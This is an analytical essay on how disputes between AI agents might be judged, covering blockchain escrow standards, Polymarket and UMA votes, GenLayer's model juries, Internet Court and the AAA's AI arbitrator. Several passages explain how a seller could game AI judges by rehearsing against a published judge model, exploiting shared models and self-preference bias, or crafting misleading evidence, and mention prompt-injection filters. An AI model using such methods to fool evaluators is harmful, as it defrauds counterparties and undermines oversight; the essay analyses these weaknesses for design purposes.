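ERC-8183 leaves reputation to another draft standard, ERC-8004, which provides public registries of agents and of reviews about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004 records on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, and flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated false identities. Making or ruining a reputation cost a median of less than 6 cents.

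One weakness is simple arithmetic. The registry averages the reviews, but a review can contain almost any number. If an agent has n reviews averaging m, one more review of value x changes the average to

(n × m + x) / (n + 1).

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9 out of 100. A single review of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. An accomplice can restore an evaluator's standing just as easily as an enemy can ruin it, so standing in such a registry is no substitute for a bond.

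### Who can corrupt a program

ERC-8183 also allows the evaluator to be a smart contract, such as one that checks a mathematical proof. B can't bribe a contract, but it can bribe the people the contract depends on. Whoever writes the test can leave out the check that B's junk would fail. If the test compares postcodes with an address register, whoever supplies the register can alter it. And anyone who can upgrade the contract can change the rules after A has paid.

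The standard's example code lets an administrator replace the whole contract while it holds other people's money. The administrator can also raise the platform's fee during a job until nothing is left for B. Crapis and colleagues advise against optional add-on programs that can change once a job exists, but their own example contract can change during a job.

The example code also lacks a safeguard that the written standard requires. When A pays, it is supposed to state the price it expects, so that the payment fails if the price has changed. Without this check, B could raise the price just before A's payment goes through, up to the amount A has authorised the contract to withdraw. A marketplace can correct these flaws, but only if someone compares the code with the standard.

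With a simple arbiter, therefore, no one can bribe an evaluator to decide a single sale, but someone could still bribe the contract's administrator to decide all of them. If a thousand escrows of $10,000 share a contract, its administrator controls $10 million, and hardly anyone could post a bond that large. However, everyone can see a change to a public contract, whereas a bribed evaluator's false verdict looks like an ordinary mistake.

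That visibility would be useful if changes took effect only after a delay. With a 30-day delay and jobs that last a week, every job already open when the administrator announced a change would finish under the old rules. A program would then be harder to corrupt than an evaluator that uses judgment, because the evaluator depends on the same contract and also on a prompt, a model and whoever runs them.

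### Evaluators that share a model

An AI evaluator can favour a seller without any secret arrangement. Google Cloud's *Virtuals Protocol* explains that Gemini 3 Flash serves as one of ACP's general evaluators. The same model powers Butler, the agent people use to buy from sellers on the platform, and sellers can use it too. Suppose B's agent fills the empty fields in the dataset with values it judges plausible. An evaluator built on the same model will probably judge them plausible too. The junk then passes more often, as it would if B had bribed the evaluator, but no bond can deter this because nobody has broken a rule.

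Models may also prefer their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models used as judges scored their own text above other text that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the preference grew stronger. The study used older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, but if any such preference remains, a seller that knows which model will judge has a reason to write with the same one. The preference would matter more in judging a marketing study than a table of postcodes.

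Relying on one developer creates a related risk. If one company's model judges most sales, a single update can change thousands of verdicts, and anyone who can influence that update could sell that influence. An employee of the developer, or a small firm that adapts the model for evaluation, has less to lose than the developer does, just as a technician has less to lose than a cloud company.

Using models from different developers helps only if they make different mistakes. ThoughtProof, which builds evaluators that combine several models, described a small test of this in the ERC-8183 discussion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek Chat each assessed 100 prompts. They were unanimous on 49 of the 50 clear cases but disagreed on 10 of the 50 borderline ones. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek were almost equally strict, so ThoughtProof counted "effectively 2 distinct levels, not 3". This is weak evidence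 that the two models make the same mistakes, because ten disagreements are very few and equally strict judges can still make different mistakes.

A's risk depends on how often the models approve the same junk. Suppose two evaluators each pass junk 5% of the time, and B gets paid only if both approve. If their mistakes are independent, junk passes 0.25% of the time, but if they make the same mistakes, it still passes 5% of the time and the second evaluator adds no protection. Requiring both approvals also means that an honest B gets paid less often. If each evaluator independently passes good data 90% of the time, both pass it only 81% of the time.

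### Drawing the evaluator at random

A random draw makes it harder for B to arrange a verdict in advance. One developer in the ERC-8183 discussion has built a system that assigns evaluators at random, with better odds for those who put down larger stakes. Evaluators become eligible 24 hours after staking. A can't choose itself as evaluator, and B can get its own evaluator only by luck. The system was running on a test network and had just received its first outside evaluators, so nobody knows how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

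The timing of the draw matters a great deal. This system draws the evaluator when A pays, so B knows who it is before starting work. If B secretly controls 10% of the stakes, it can send junk whenever the draw picks an evaluator it controls and work honestly the rest of the time.

If the draw came after delivery, B would have to choose between honest work and junk before knowing who would judge it. If all other evaluators judged correctly, junk would earn B $10,000 × 0.1 = $1,000 on average, compared with $4,000 for honest work. Junk would pay better only if B held more than 40% of the stakes. ERC-8183 requires A to name the evaluator at the start, but A could name a contract that picks the actual judge after delivery.

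A draw doesn't prevent B from bribing the chosen evaluator once B knows who it is, and it doesn't reveal which evaluators share an owner. One suggestion in the discussion is an outside service that estimates whether two addresses are independent. That service would also be an arbiter that exercises judgment, and B would have reason to bribe it.

### Fixing the whole procedure in advance

*RFC: Procedure Manifests* (2026), a proposal on the same forum, would leave the evaluator much less to decide. When the parties sign, they would agree on the requirements, the judge models, the exact prompts and the number of runs. They would also settle what counts as evidence, who wins if the result is unclear, and how to divide the money. Either party could run the judge before starting a dispute.

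If anyone can repeat the evaluation, a bribed operator that approves obvious junk will almost certainly be exposed. The probability of detection, d, is then close to 1, so the prospect of losing $20,000 in fees deters a $10,000 fraud without any bond.

The protection is weaker in close cases. One participant had used a language model, with its version and settings fixed, as the acceptance test for a delivery contract. When the same model judged the same evidence again, about 4% of the verdicts changed, mostly where the work only partly met a requirement. People are most likely to dispute these cases, and a corrupt operator can blame a false verdict in them on chance.

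The operator may also be able to choose which genuine results to submit. Suppose the contract calls for five runs, decided by majority, and a poor file has a 20% chance of passing each run. The file would win a majority 5.8% of the time. If the operator secretly made twenty runs and submitted the five most favourable, the file would need at least three passes in twenty, which would happen 79% of the time.

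Participants have proposed numbering the permitted runs in advance and accepting only results tied to those numbers. The company hosting the model would have to sign a receipt for each run and refuse to run the same number twice. An openly available model on a carefully controlled machine could avoid the problem by giving the same answer every time. This part of the proposal is still under discussion.

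Even the arithmetic can leave room for a choice. In an early example, three models each judged a website five times, and a ruling counted only if the model's confidence reached 0.7. The contract didn't specify how to combine each model's five confidence figures. One participant constructed a case in which a model reported 0.99 twice and 0.69 three times. The supplier gets paid if the contract uses the mean, which is 0.81, but the client gets a refund if it uses the median, which is 0.69.

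Under a revised draft, the models' confidence no longer counts and all the judges must agree. If they don't, the outcome is a default that the parties chose beforehand. This fixes the earlier weakness, but the party the default favours now needs to corrupt only one judge.

The participants acknowledge that a complete procedure can still be bad, because the parties may have agreed on the wrong requirements. B can also practise on the published judge before delivering.

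*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a private procedure for such disputes. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and is not an adopted standard. The draft lists Stone's affiliation as the company SwarmSync.AI. Under the procedure, code settles questions such as whether a signature is valid or an agent exceeded its authority. Arbitrators decide questions of quality by applying acceptance checks that the parties wrote before the work began, and they can split the payment.

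If an arbitrator fails to answer, Stone recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing a new panel, so that A can't get a refund by paying an arbitrator to stay silent. However, the draft's table of default settings still lists a refund to the buyer.

AI panels decide disputes over sums up to $1,000, and human arbitrators decide larger ones, so they would decide A and B's dispute. A would pay $1,000 to file it and get the fee back if it won. Even a baseless complaint would be worth filing if it had more than about a 9% chance of recovering the $10,000. For small jobs, the fee could discourage valid complaints, because the $1 minimum is more than the average ACP job earns.

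A verifiable random function selects the arbitrators. Only the holder of a secret key can compute the result, but anyone can check it afterwards. Because the result depends on the text of the complaint, a key holder working with A could reword the complaint until the function selected friendly arbitrators. SwarmSync also compiles the list the function draws from, so a party could gain more by corrupting the list than by bribing anyone on it. Stone postpones open pools, which anyone can join by putting down a stake, until lawyers have reviewed them.

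## Votes by token holders and juries of AI models

An open pool of voters already settles disputes on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. A share in "Yes" pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 9 cents implies a chance of about 9%. Smart contracts hold the stakes and pay the winners according to the answer from an oracle built by the UMA project. When people dispute an answer, anyone who holds UMA's tokens can vote on it, and voters with more tokens have more votes.

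GenLayer, a newer blockchain, gives a similar job to a jury of language models. Having many judges should make it harder to bribe or fool enough of them to change the decision, but only if they don't all copy one another or make the same mistakes.

### From a bonded answer to a vote

Polymarket describes the procedure in its documentation:

1. Once the outcome seems clear, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
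2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the contract treats the answer as true and pays out.
3. A challenge leads to a second proposal, which people can challenge too.
4. After a second challenge, both sides have 24 to 48 hours to post evidence in UMA's online chat channels.
5. UMA's token holders then vote for about 48 hours.

Few questions reach a vote by token holders. According to UMA's *What is a prediction market dispute*, its oracle had settled more than 22,000 answers, of which people disputed 1.67%, or about 370. The arbiter for the other 98% was a fixed rule that counts an answer as true if nobody challenges it in time.

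That rule works only if somebody is watching and can afford to object. If a challenger who turns out to be wrong loses the $750, a trader with $100 at stake gains on average from challenging only if the chance of winning is above 88% (750/850). A buyer with $10,000 at stake needs only a 7% chance.

A and B could settle the dataset sale in this way. B would assert that the file meets the specification, and the escrow would pay B unless A's agent objected within two hours, ample time for a program to run its tests. But if the dispute went to a vote, A would have to show the voters, who are strangers, a million customer records. A public vote is better suited to facts that anyone can look up.

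The procedure is also less automatic than it was. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a newer contract for Polymarket in which an unchallenged answer takes effect only when an account with special permission settles it. Disputed answers still go to the token holders.

### Why voters aim at the majority

UMA's voters are meant to act as "reasonable strangers" and converge on a Schelling point, the answer people pick when they want to match others without consulting them. For example, two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. To encourage this, UMA rewards voters who side with the majority and takes tokens from those who don't.

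Suppose a voter gains r by voting with the majority and loses s by voting against it, and believes that the majority will choose Yes with probability m. The voter expects to earn

Yes: m × r − (1 − m) × s, No: (1 − m) × r − m × s.

Voting Yes earns more whenever the voter thinks the chance that most others will vote Yes (m) is above 0.5. The true answer affects the vote only if it affects what the voter expects others to do. Suppose the reward for voting with the majority (r) and the penalty for voting against it (s) are both $10. A voter who is 90% sure that the right answer is No, but thinks there is a 70% chance that most others will vote Yes, expects to gain $4 by voting Yes and to lose $4 by voting No.

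Honest voting can still be stable, because voting for the truth pays best when everyone expects the others to do the same. But if everyone expects the others to follow the largest token holders, following them pays best. The models in CoopEval faced a similar problem, since both cooperation and universal defection were equilibria. Voters can easily coordinate on the truth when it is obvious, but questions with obvious answers seldom reach a vote.

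Few people would study a dispute without a reward. *The problem with slashing or majority rewards*, a formal analysis from a16z crypto, part of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, shows that rewarding voters who side with the majority and penalizing those who don't can induce informed voting. But voters still choose what to learn about, and they may predict the majority better by spending a minute asking how the large holders will vote than by spending an hour studying the market's rules.

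The same incentive allows a bribe that may cost nothing, which designers of voting systems call a P + epsilon attack. Someone who wants a false Yes promises $21 to every person who votes Yes, payable only if Yes loses. With the rewards above, each voter then faces these payoffs:

| Your vote | Yes wins | No wins |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +$10 | +$11 (the $21 bribe less the $10 penalty) |
| No | −$10 | +$10 |

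Voting Yes now pays better however the others vote. If everyone votes Yes, Yes wins and the briber owes nothing. But the briber must show that it could pay. For a thousand voters, it might do this by locking $21,000 in a smart contract. Some voters might refuse anyway, because a reputation for false verdicts would make their tokens less valuable.

### The Ukraine minerals deal

In March 2025, people were betting on Polymarket on whether President Trump would accept a deal over Ukraine's rare earth minerals before April, and trading exceeded $7 million. The rules required official confirmation from both governments, according to Coinlive's *Polymarket Under Scrutiny for $7M Trump-Ukraine Deal Bet*. CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Faces Backlash as $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Bet Resolves Incorrectly* reports that the market's estimate of the chance of a deal rose from 9% to 100% between March 24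 and 25. The contract paid the people who had bet on Yes, although no deal had taken place.

Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a security researcher, Vladimir S., who called the vote a possible "governance attack". He said one large holder cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of all votes, through three accounts and profited from the false result.

A Polymarket user called Tenadome disagreed. In a post that Digital Money Box's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* reproduces, Tenadome wrote that the same large holders vote in every dispute, that most of them have ties to UMA's team, and that they don't trade on Polymarket. Tenadome said these holders had ignored a clarification of the rules "to get their rewards and avoid being slashed".

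Neither account comes with proof, but Tenadome's is more damaging to the design. An attacker who buys a quarter of the votes needs a lot of money and a market where the attack would be profitable. If Tenadome is right, the voters produced a false answer without any attack, because they followed their incentive to match one another.

Polymarket said the market had resolved too soon, since nobody had confirmed a deal. But it denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds, according to Cryptonewz (2025). So the platform could clarify the rules of its own market, but it let the token holders' verdict stand. Ethereum's operators, by contrast, overruled the contract after The DAO.

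UMA used to settle a dispute by simple majority and has raised the required agreement to 65%. If no answer reaches that level, the vote goes to another round. For a holder with 25% of the votes cast, this changes the calculation as follows:

| | Simple majority | 65% required |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the other votes the holder needs to impose an answer | Just over 33% | 53% |
| Share of the other votes that everyone else needs to defeat the holder | Just under 67% | 87% |

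The higher threshold makes a false verdict harder to impose but a true one easier to block. A holder with more than 35% could block every verdict alone, and the money stays locked while the rounds continue.

### What counts as a suit

The minerals market got a false answer even though its rule was fairly clear. A few months later, in another market, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would appear in public in a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025, but nobody had defined "suit". Trading exceeded $200 million, although that figure counts every resale, so less money depended on the verdict.

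People bet on whether Zelensky would wear a suit, and he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay published by a16z crypto, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall notes that the BBC and the *New York Post* called the outfit a suit. Others objected that the jacket and trousers didn't match and that Zelensky wore no tie. People challenged both Yes and No as the answer, and holders of UMA's token voted for No. Traders accused large holders of deciding the outcome, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation. Hall points out that token holders can vote on markets in which they have placed bets, so even an honest verdict looks suspect.

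The dispute over this jacket is a good example of one that the terms did not provide for. The vote settled it within days, which a program with no definition of "suit" could not have done. But voters chose a definition after traders had placed their bets. A vote also produces a total without reasons, so traders in the next market about clothing can't tell whether voters based their decision on the tie or the trousers.

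Naming a fixed source in advance would avoid the argument over definitions, but it went wrong in three markets that Hall describes. One depended on when a US government website would show that a federal shutdown had ended. Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, 2025, but the site didn't change until November 13, so traders who had correctly chosen the 12th as the end date lost. Another market relied on an online map of territorial control in Ukraine, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. The third, on Venezuela's presidential election, had more than $6 million in trades and two possible standards, "official information" and "a consensus of credible reporting". These led to opposite results, because the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud.

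### Language models on the same disputes

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested whether language models would have reached the same results as UMA. From 140,582 Polymarket questions collected by October 2025, they identified 558 disputed ones and kept the 259 that had a final answer. About a third of the disputed questions were about sport, a fifth about politics and a sixth about cryptocurrency.

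The researchers asked five models with web search to decide each case under the market's rules, using only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and the researchers counted its majority answer.

| Model | Same result as UMA | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
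| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

UMA can be wrong, so agreeing with it doesn't show that a model is right. In the minerals market, a model could have agreed with UMA only by confirming a deal that didn't exist. In some of the remaining 10% of cases, the model may therefore have been right and UMA wrong, but the study can't identify them because it has no independent set of correct answers.

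Other features of the test may make the models look better than they are. The time limit was set only in the prompt, so a web search could still have found a report of the verdict. The paper gives no score for a program that always answers No, which would do well if most disputed markets resolve to No. Under Polymarket's procedure, a single challenge leads to a second proposal, not a vote. The sample required only one challenge, so it probably includes markets that token holders never voted on, which are likely to be easier.

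The researchers also tested whether models could predict which markets would end in a dispute. They paired 549 disputed markets with 549 undisputed ones and gave four models only the rules and dates. Guessing would be right half the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time but identified only a third of the disputed markets. DeepSeek V3.1 was right 54% of the time, Qwen Max 47% and GPT-4o 40%.

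Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events outside the text, such as conflicting reports or late confirmations. But the wording does carry some information, which GPT-4o misinterpreted. Its score of 40% on 1,098 markets is too far below half to be chance, and reversing all its answers would have made 60% of them right. Even 60% accuracy is little help to A and B, who want to know before signing whether a simple escrow will be enough. If nobody can tell from a contract whether it will lead to a dispute, they have to appoint a judge in advance, even though they will probably never need one.

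### One model, fixed in advance

Hall would let a single model decide such markets. Whoever creates the market records the exact model, prompt and permitted sources on the blockchain, and traders who dislike those choices can stay away. Hall argues that the model has no stake in the result and that manipulating it would be harder than bribing a voter or editing a map. The model will make mistakes, but he thinks traders can allow for them as long as it is predictable.

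This argument works well for bets. If everyone knows that the model answers No in unclear cases, Yes shares become cheaper, and nobody who buys them has reason to complain. The evidence is also usually written by reporters rather than traders. But in the dataset sale, B writes the evidence, so B could practise on a model that was fixed in advance.

### How GenLayer's jury works

GenLayer tries to avoid depending on one model. Its validators, the operators who run the network's computers, each connect a language model of their choice. A contract can then ask a question in ordinary language, such as whether a file meets its specification. GenLayer describes what happens next:

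1. A validator chosen as leader runs the contract with its own model and proposes a result.
2. The other validators run the contract with their own models and submit encrypted votes, so they can't copy one another's.
3. They reveal the votes. If a majority accepts the leader's result, a period for appeals begins.
4. If they can't agree, another leader may try, or the network may record the case as undetermined.
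5. Once the appeal period has passed, the result is permanent.

The first panel has five validators. Anyone can appeal by posting a bond, and each appeal doubles the panel, up to about 1,000 validators. A successful appellant earns a reward, and an unsuccessful one may lose the bond. GenLayer's overview describes a new panel for each appeal, but GenLayer's *Appeals Process* describes adding new validators to the original ones. The difference matters to a party that suspects the first five of taking bribes.

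Two language models rarely produce the same text, so the network needs a test of whether two results are equivalent. In GenLayer's sample program, a player asks a wizard for the gold coin it guards, much as in Freysa. Each validator's model outputs a decision on whether to hand over the coin, and the program compares only those decisions. In the dataset sale, one model's result might mention a few wrong postcodes and another's some misspelled cities, but the results would still match if both verdicts were "pay B". A developer can also use a language model to compare the results, which allows richer verdicts but adds another judgement that may be wrong.

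### What five jurors add

GenLayer bases its design on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majorities. Suppose each of five jurors is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.991.

The jury of five is wrong in fewer than one case in a hundred, compared with one in ten for a single juror. But if all five make exactly the same mistakes, the jury is also wrong in one case in ten.

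Real juries presumably fall in between. A simple way to describe this is to let the jurors share every answer in a fraction s of cases and judge independently in the rest. If an independent panel of n jurors is right with probability Pₙ, the jury is right with probability

0.9 × s + Pₙ × (1 − s).

| Jurors | Independent (s = 0) | Half shared (s = 0.5) | Identical (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
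| 5 | 99.1% | 94.6% | 90% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 95.0% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% | 90% |

With half of the answers shared, the first five jurors bring nearly all the benefit, and an appeal to a thousand adds almost nothing.

Larger panels can also be less accurate. If a case is so misleading that each juror has only a 40% chance of getting it right, the majority of a panel of five independent jurors will be right 32% of the time, and the majority of a panel of eleven only 25%. A party whose arguments are as persuasive as the comments in Wang and colleagues' experiment might create such cases deliberately, and would then want to appeal to the largest panel available.

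### How often models make the same mistakes

The jury's value therefore depends on how often different models make the same mistakes, and there is little evidence on this. In January 2026, GenLayer was still working out the mathematics and planned to measure the effect on a test network, according to its *Announcing Testnet Bradbury*. ThoughtProof's test was too small to settle the question, and the experiments on whether attacks that work on one model also work on others gave conflicting results.

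The UMA replay could have supplied a better figure. DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from UMA's result in 27, 28 and 31 of the 259 markets. If these departures were independent, a majority of the three would depart from UMA's result in about 9 markets. If they overlapped as much as possible, a majority would depart in 28, so a jury of three would be no better than Qwen alone. Wen and colleagues report only each model's total, which fits both cases. Even the overlap would not always indicate shared mistakes, because accurate models would depart together wherever UMA was wrong.

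### Why jurors may choose the same model

GenLayer pays validators who vote with the majority and penalises those who don't, so they have the same incentive as UMA's token holders. This affects which model they choose. Suppose the other four validators all run one popular model, which is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. A fifth validator that runs the popular model is always in the majority. If it runs a different model that is equally accurate but makes independent mistakes, it agrees with the others only when both are right or both are wrong:

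0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

It pays the penalty in 18% of cases. Even a model that never made a mistake would be in the minority 10% of the time, whenever the popular model was wrong, so a penalty meant for careless jurors would fall on the only accurate one.

GenLayer wants validators to use diverse models and suggests that its foundation could pay extra to those who run the least used ones. If a vote with the majority earns $1 and a vote against it loses $1, a validator running the popular model earns $1 a case, while one running an equally accurate alternative earns an average of $0.64. A bonus of more than 36 cents a case would make the alternative more profitable. But validators would report their own models, so they could run the popular model and claim the bonus for a rare one. Remote attestation could expose this, but it would again require trusting the hardware.

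Concentration also helps an attacker. Say B has practised until its junk file always fools one popular model and never fools any other. The file passes if at least three of five randomly chosen jurors run that model:

| Share of validators that run the model | Chance that the junk passes |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% |

If good data passes 99% of the time, the gap between the pass rates of good and junk data drops below the required 0.6 once the model's share exceeds about 44%. A larger panel on appeal would protect A further if that share is below half, but would favour B if it is above half.

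Validators can also alter what their models read. GenLayer calls this "greyboxing" and intends it partly for filters against prompt injection, including injections that work on every model. Different filters would make it harder for B to practice, but, like a secret judge, they would also stop an honest party from testing its file beforehand. A party also couldn't be sure that a juror had read the evidence as submitted. Hall instead proposes fixing everything in public.

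A validator could save the cost of running a model by always accepting the leader's result. GenLayer estimates that this stops being worthwhile if validators receive 60 to 100 times the cost of running the models. If the models cost 5 cents for a case, the fee would be $3 to $5. That is trivial for a $10,000 sale, but several times what an average job on Virtuals' platform earns.

### Internet Court

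GenLayer's jury decides disputes for Internet Court, a system for agreements between agents. A March 2026 version ran on a test blockchain with play money. On July 10, 2026, a group of 27 companies launched Internet Court as an open standard, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), which discloses a business connection to one of the companies it covers. The GenLayer Foundation leads the group, whose other members include the cryptocurrency exchange OKX and Matter Labs, which developed the blockchain technology GenLayer runs on. The digital wallet MetaMask supports the group. The standard links existing tools for identity, payment and escrow, including ERC-8183, and can send disputes to GenLayer, UMA or another service, Kleros.

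The launch report doesn't include the number of cases decided, and the network behind the jury was still experimental earlier in the year. GenLayer planned to run three test networks, of which Bradbury was the second, and then security audits before its full launch. Some projects were already using GenLayer's Studio for real work, but the Studio is a centralised simulation, so its users depend on its operator no matter how many models take part. GenLayer lists several cryptocurrency investors among its backers, including Arrington Capital and Arthur Hayes's fund Maelstrom.

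Internet Court's *internetcourt* (2026), the instructions for agents that use the March version, describes how a case would run. One agent writes a statement for the jury to assess, adds guidelines and rules of evidence, and puts money in escrow. The other agent accepts. If both later propose the same outcome, the contract pays at once without involving a model. Otherwise, either side can raise a dispute. Each side then submits evidence once, and the jury finds for one of them or declares the case undetermined.

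One sample statement concerns a dataset with at least 10,000 labelled examples that are more than 95% accurate. The jury would have trouble deciding it, because evidence has to be plain text, with no files or links, and the sample agreement limits each side to 10,000 characters. If a customer record is 50 characters long, A can show the jury only 200 of the million records in B's file. If 1% of the records are faulty, A can submit 200 of the 10,000 bad ones, and B can answer with 200 good ones. Both would be telling the truth, but the jury would learn nothing about how common the errors are. A and B would do better to agree in advance on a way to draw a random sample that either of them could repeat.

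Each party can submit evidence only once, and anyone can read what has been submitted. Whoever goes second can answer the other side's case without facing a reply, so both parties have a reason to wait until just before the deadline.

If the verdict is "undetermined", the escrow goes back to the agent that created the agreement, which in the dataset sale would be A, since A puts up the money. Under the sample guidelines, the jury should also lean towards "undetermined" when the evidence is ambiguous. A can therefore end up with both the file and the $10,000 by making the evidence confusing enough, without proving that the data are bad. B can ask for different guidelines before it accepts, but the March version has no verdict that would divide the money, and the jury can't ask either side to produce the file.

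## AI arbitrators inside a human arbitration body

Internet Court's jury rules on short texts and can't ask for more. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit founded in 1926, lets an AI read the parties' full submissions and draft a ruling, but a human has to sign it. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and courts usually enforce the decision, called an award.

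### From filing to award

In November 2025 the AAA introduced its AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties that involve only documents and no witnesses. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, describe the procedure:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to respond, and the case goes ahead on this platform only if both agree.
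2. Each side in turn submits its arguments, exhibits and legal authorities. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything else.
3. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. It then writes an account of the whole case, with the main issues and a timeline, and both sides can comment.
4. A human arbitrator, whom the AI picks from the AAA's roster, edits the AI's summaries of the key issues and comments on its analysis of them.
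5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs.

Having the parties confirm the summary would be useful with any judging arbiter. If the AI thought B had promised complete addresses rather than correct postcodes, B could correct the mistake before the ruling. Coded contracts gave the players in CT-Bench the same chance to correct a misunderstanding.

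The parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. A bribed arbitrator could therefore reverse a correct draft without the loser noticing, although the AAA could compare the draft with the final award. The rules require arbitrators to disclose any interest in the case, and they require the AAA to remove an arbitrator if a party objects for bias or a similar reason. Read literally, the removal rule lets a party keep objecting to arbitrators until the AI picks one the party likes.

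The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to predict how an arbitrator might decide a case. According to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the simulator needs only one party's submission. A party could therefore test several versions of its argument and file the best one, much as B could practise on its own copy of a judge. The human arbitrator is then the main protection against an argument that works only on the AI.

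### Results so far

Quinn Emanuel reported that the AI arbitrator had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to opt in. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) product page gives no number of cases, but it advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% faster, which it attributes to "early results". The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave nearly the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing", so they can't originally have come from finished cases.

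*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the AAA has also said a case will take 30–45 days instead of 60–75. That would be a cut of 40–50%, about twice the advertised one. Under the rules, two parties that use all their time need 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the stage for commenting on summaries. Most of the time is spent waiting for the parties, and a faster arbitrator can't shorten that wait.

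The rules now cover any dispute between two parties on the platform, but the product page still lists only construction cases. The AAA expects to add more complex fields, such as consumer and employment law. For A and B, the $2,500 fee is a quarter of the dataset's $10,000 price. Unless the award makes B repay the fee, A gains by filing only if its chance of recovering the $10,000 is above 25%.

### A record of what the agents accepted

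Before an arbitrator can apply the terms of a deal, the parties have to agree on what the terms were. In June 2026 the AAA and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for recording the terms behind an agent's purchase. Its draft specification, *The Standard*, requires only that a seller publish a small file at a fixed web address telling agents where to find its terms. The seller can also add a hash of the terms, ask the buyer's agent for a signature, and name a body to hear disputes.

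The hash goes into the payment record. If the seller later produces a different text, the buyer can compute the hash of its own copy and prove which version applied. This works only if the buyer has kept a copy, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash.

PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the protocol halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves. But the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes it as an audit trail and "not a checkpoint". In the draft specification, the halt comes from a separate policy that the buyer's principal writes and the buyer's software enforces.

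In an example in Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, an agent wants to commit its company to spending $25,000 a year. The company's policy lets the agent sign alone only below $10,000, so a person reads the terms and approves them first. Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* recommends a similar pause for approval before a first deal with a seller or when the terms fall under an unfamiliar country's law. It also lets a "supervisor agent" approve in place of a person, so a human decision is guaranteed only if the principal insists on one.

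The policy is a fixed rule that checks fields such as the amount and the jurisdiction. It never reads the prose of the terms, so a prompt injection hidden there can't affect it, but it can't detect an unfair clause there either. If B's terms limited B's liability to $10, and no field recorded this, A's policy would allow the purchase.

In the dataset sale, a full record would settle several questions before an arbiter looked at the file:

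| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Which version of the terms applied? | The hash in the payment record |
| Did A's agent accept it? | The agent's signature |
| What had A's principal allowed the agent to spend? | The policy in force at the time, if A saved it |
| Who hears the dispute, and under which law? | The clause that names them |
| Does "cleaned to a professional standard" allow empty fields? | An arbiter's judgement |
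| Is the file good enough? | An arbiter's examination of the records |

A program can answer the first four questions, which leaves a persuasive party less to argue about. But A and B are most likely to disagree on the last two. The American Arbitration Association itself states that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable", and its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that the protocol doesn't solve hallucinations, model mistakes or questions about an agent's authority.

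### AI judges that follow the law closely

Experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago suggest that language models may be less flexible than human judges. This matters because people usually want an intelligent arbiter for its ability to be flexible where a script can't.

In their 2025 paper *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and in whether the defendant was sympathetic. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges. It did not influence GPT-4o, which followed precedent, as law students had in the earlier experiment. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

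Their 2026 paper *Silicon Formalism* repeated the comparison with GPT-5, using a car accident case in which the judge had to decide which state's law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while the 61 federal judges who had decided the case did so 52% of the time.

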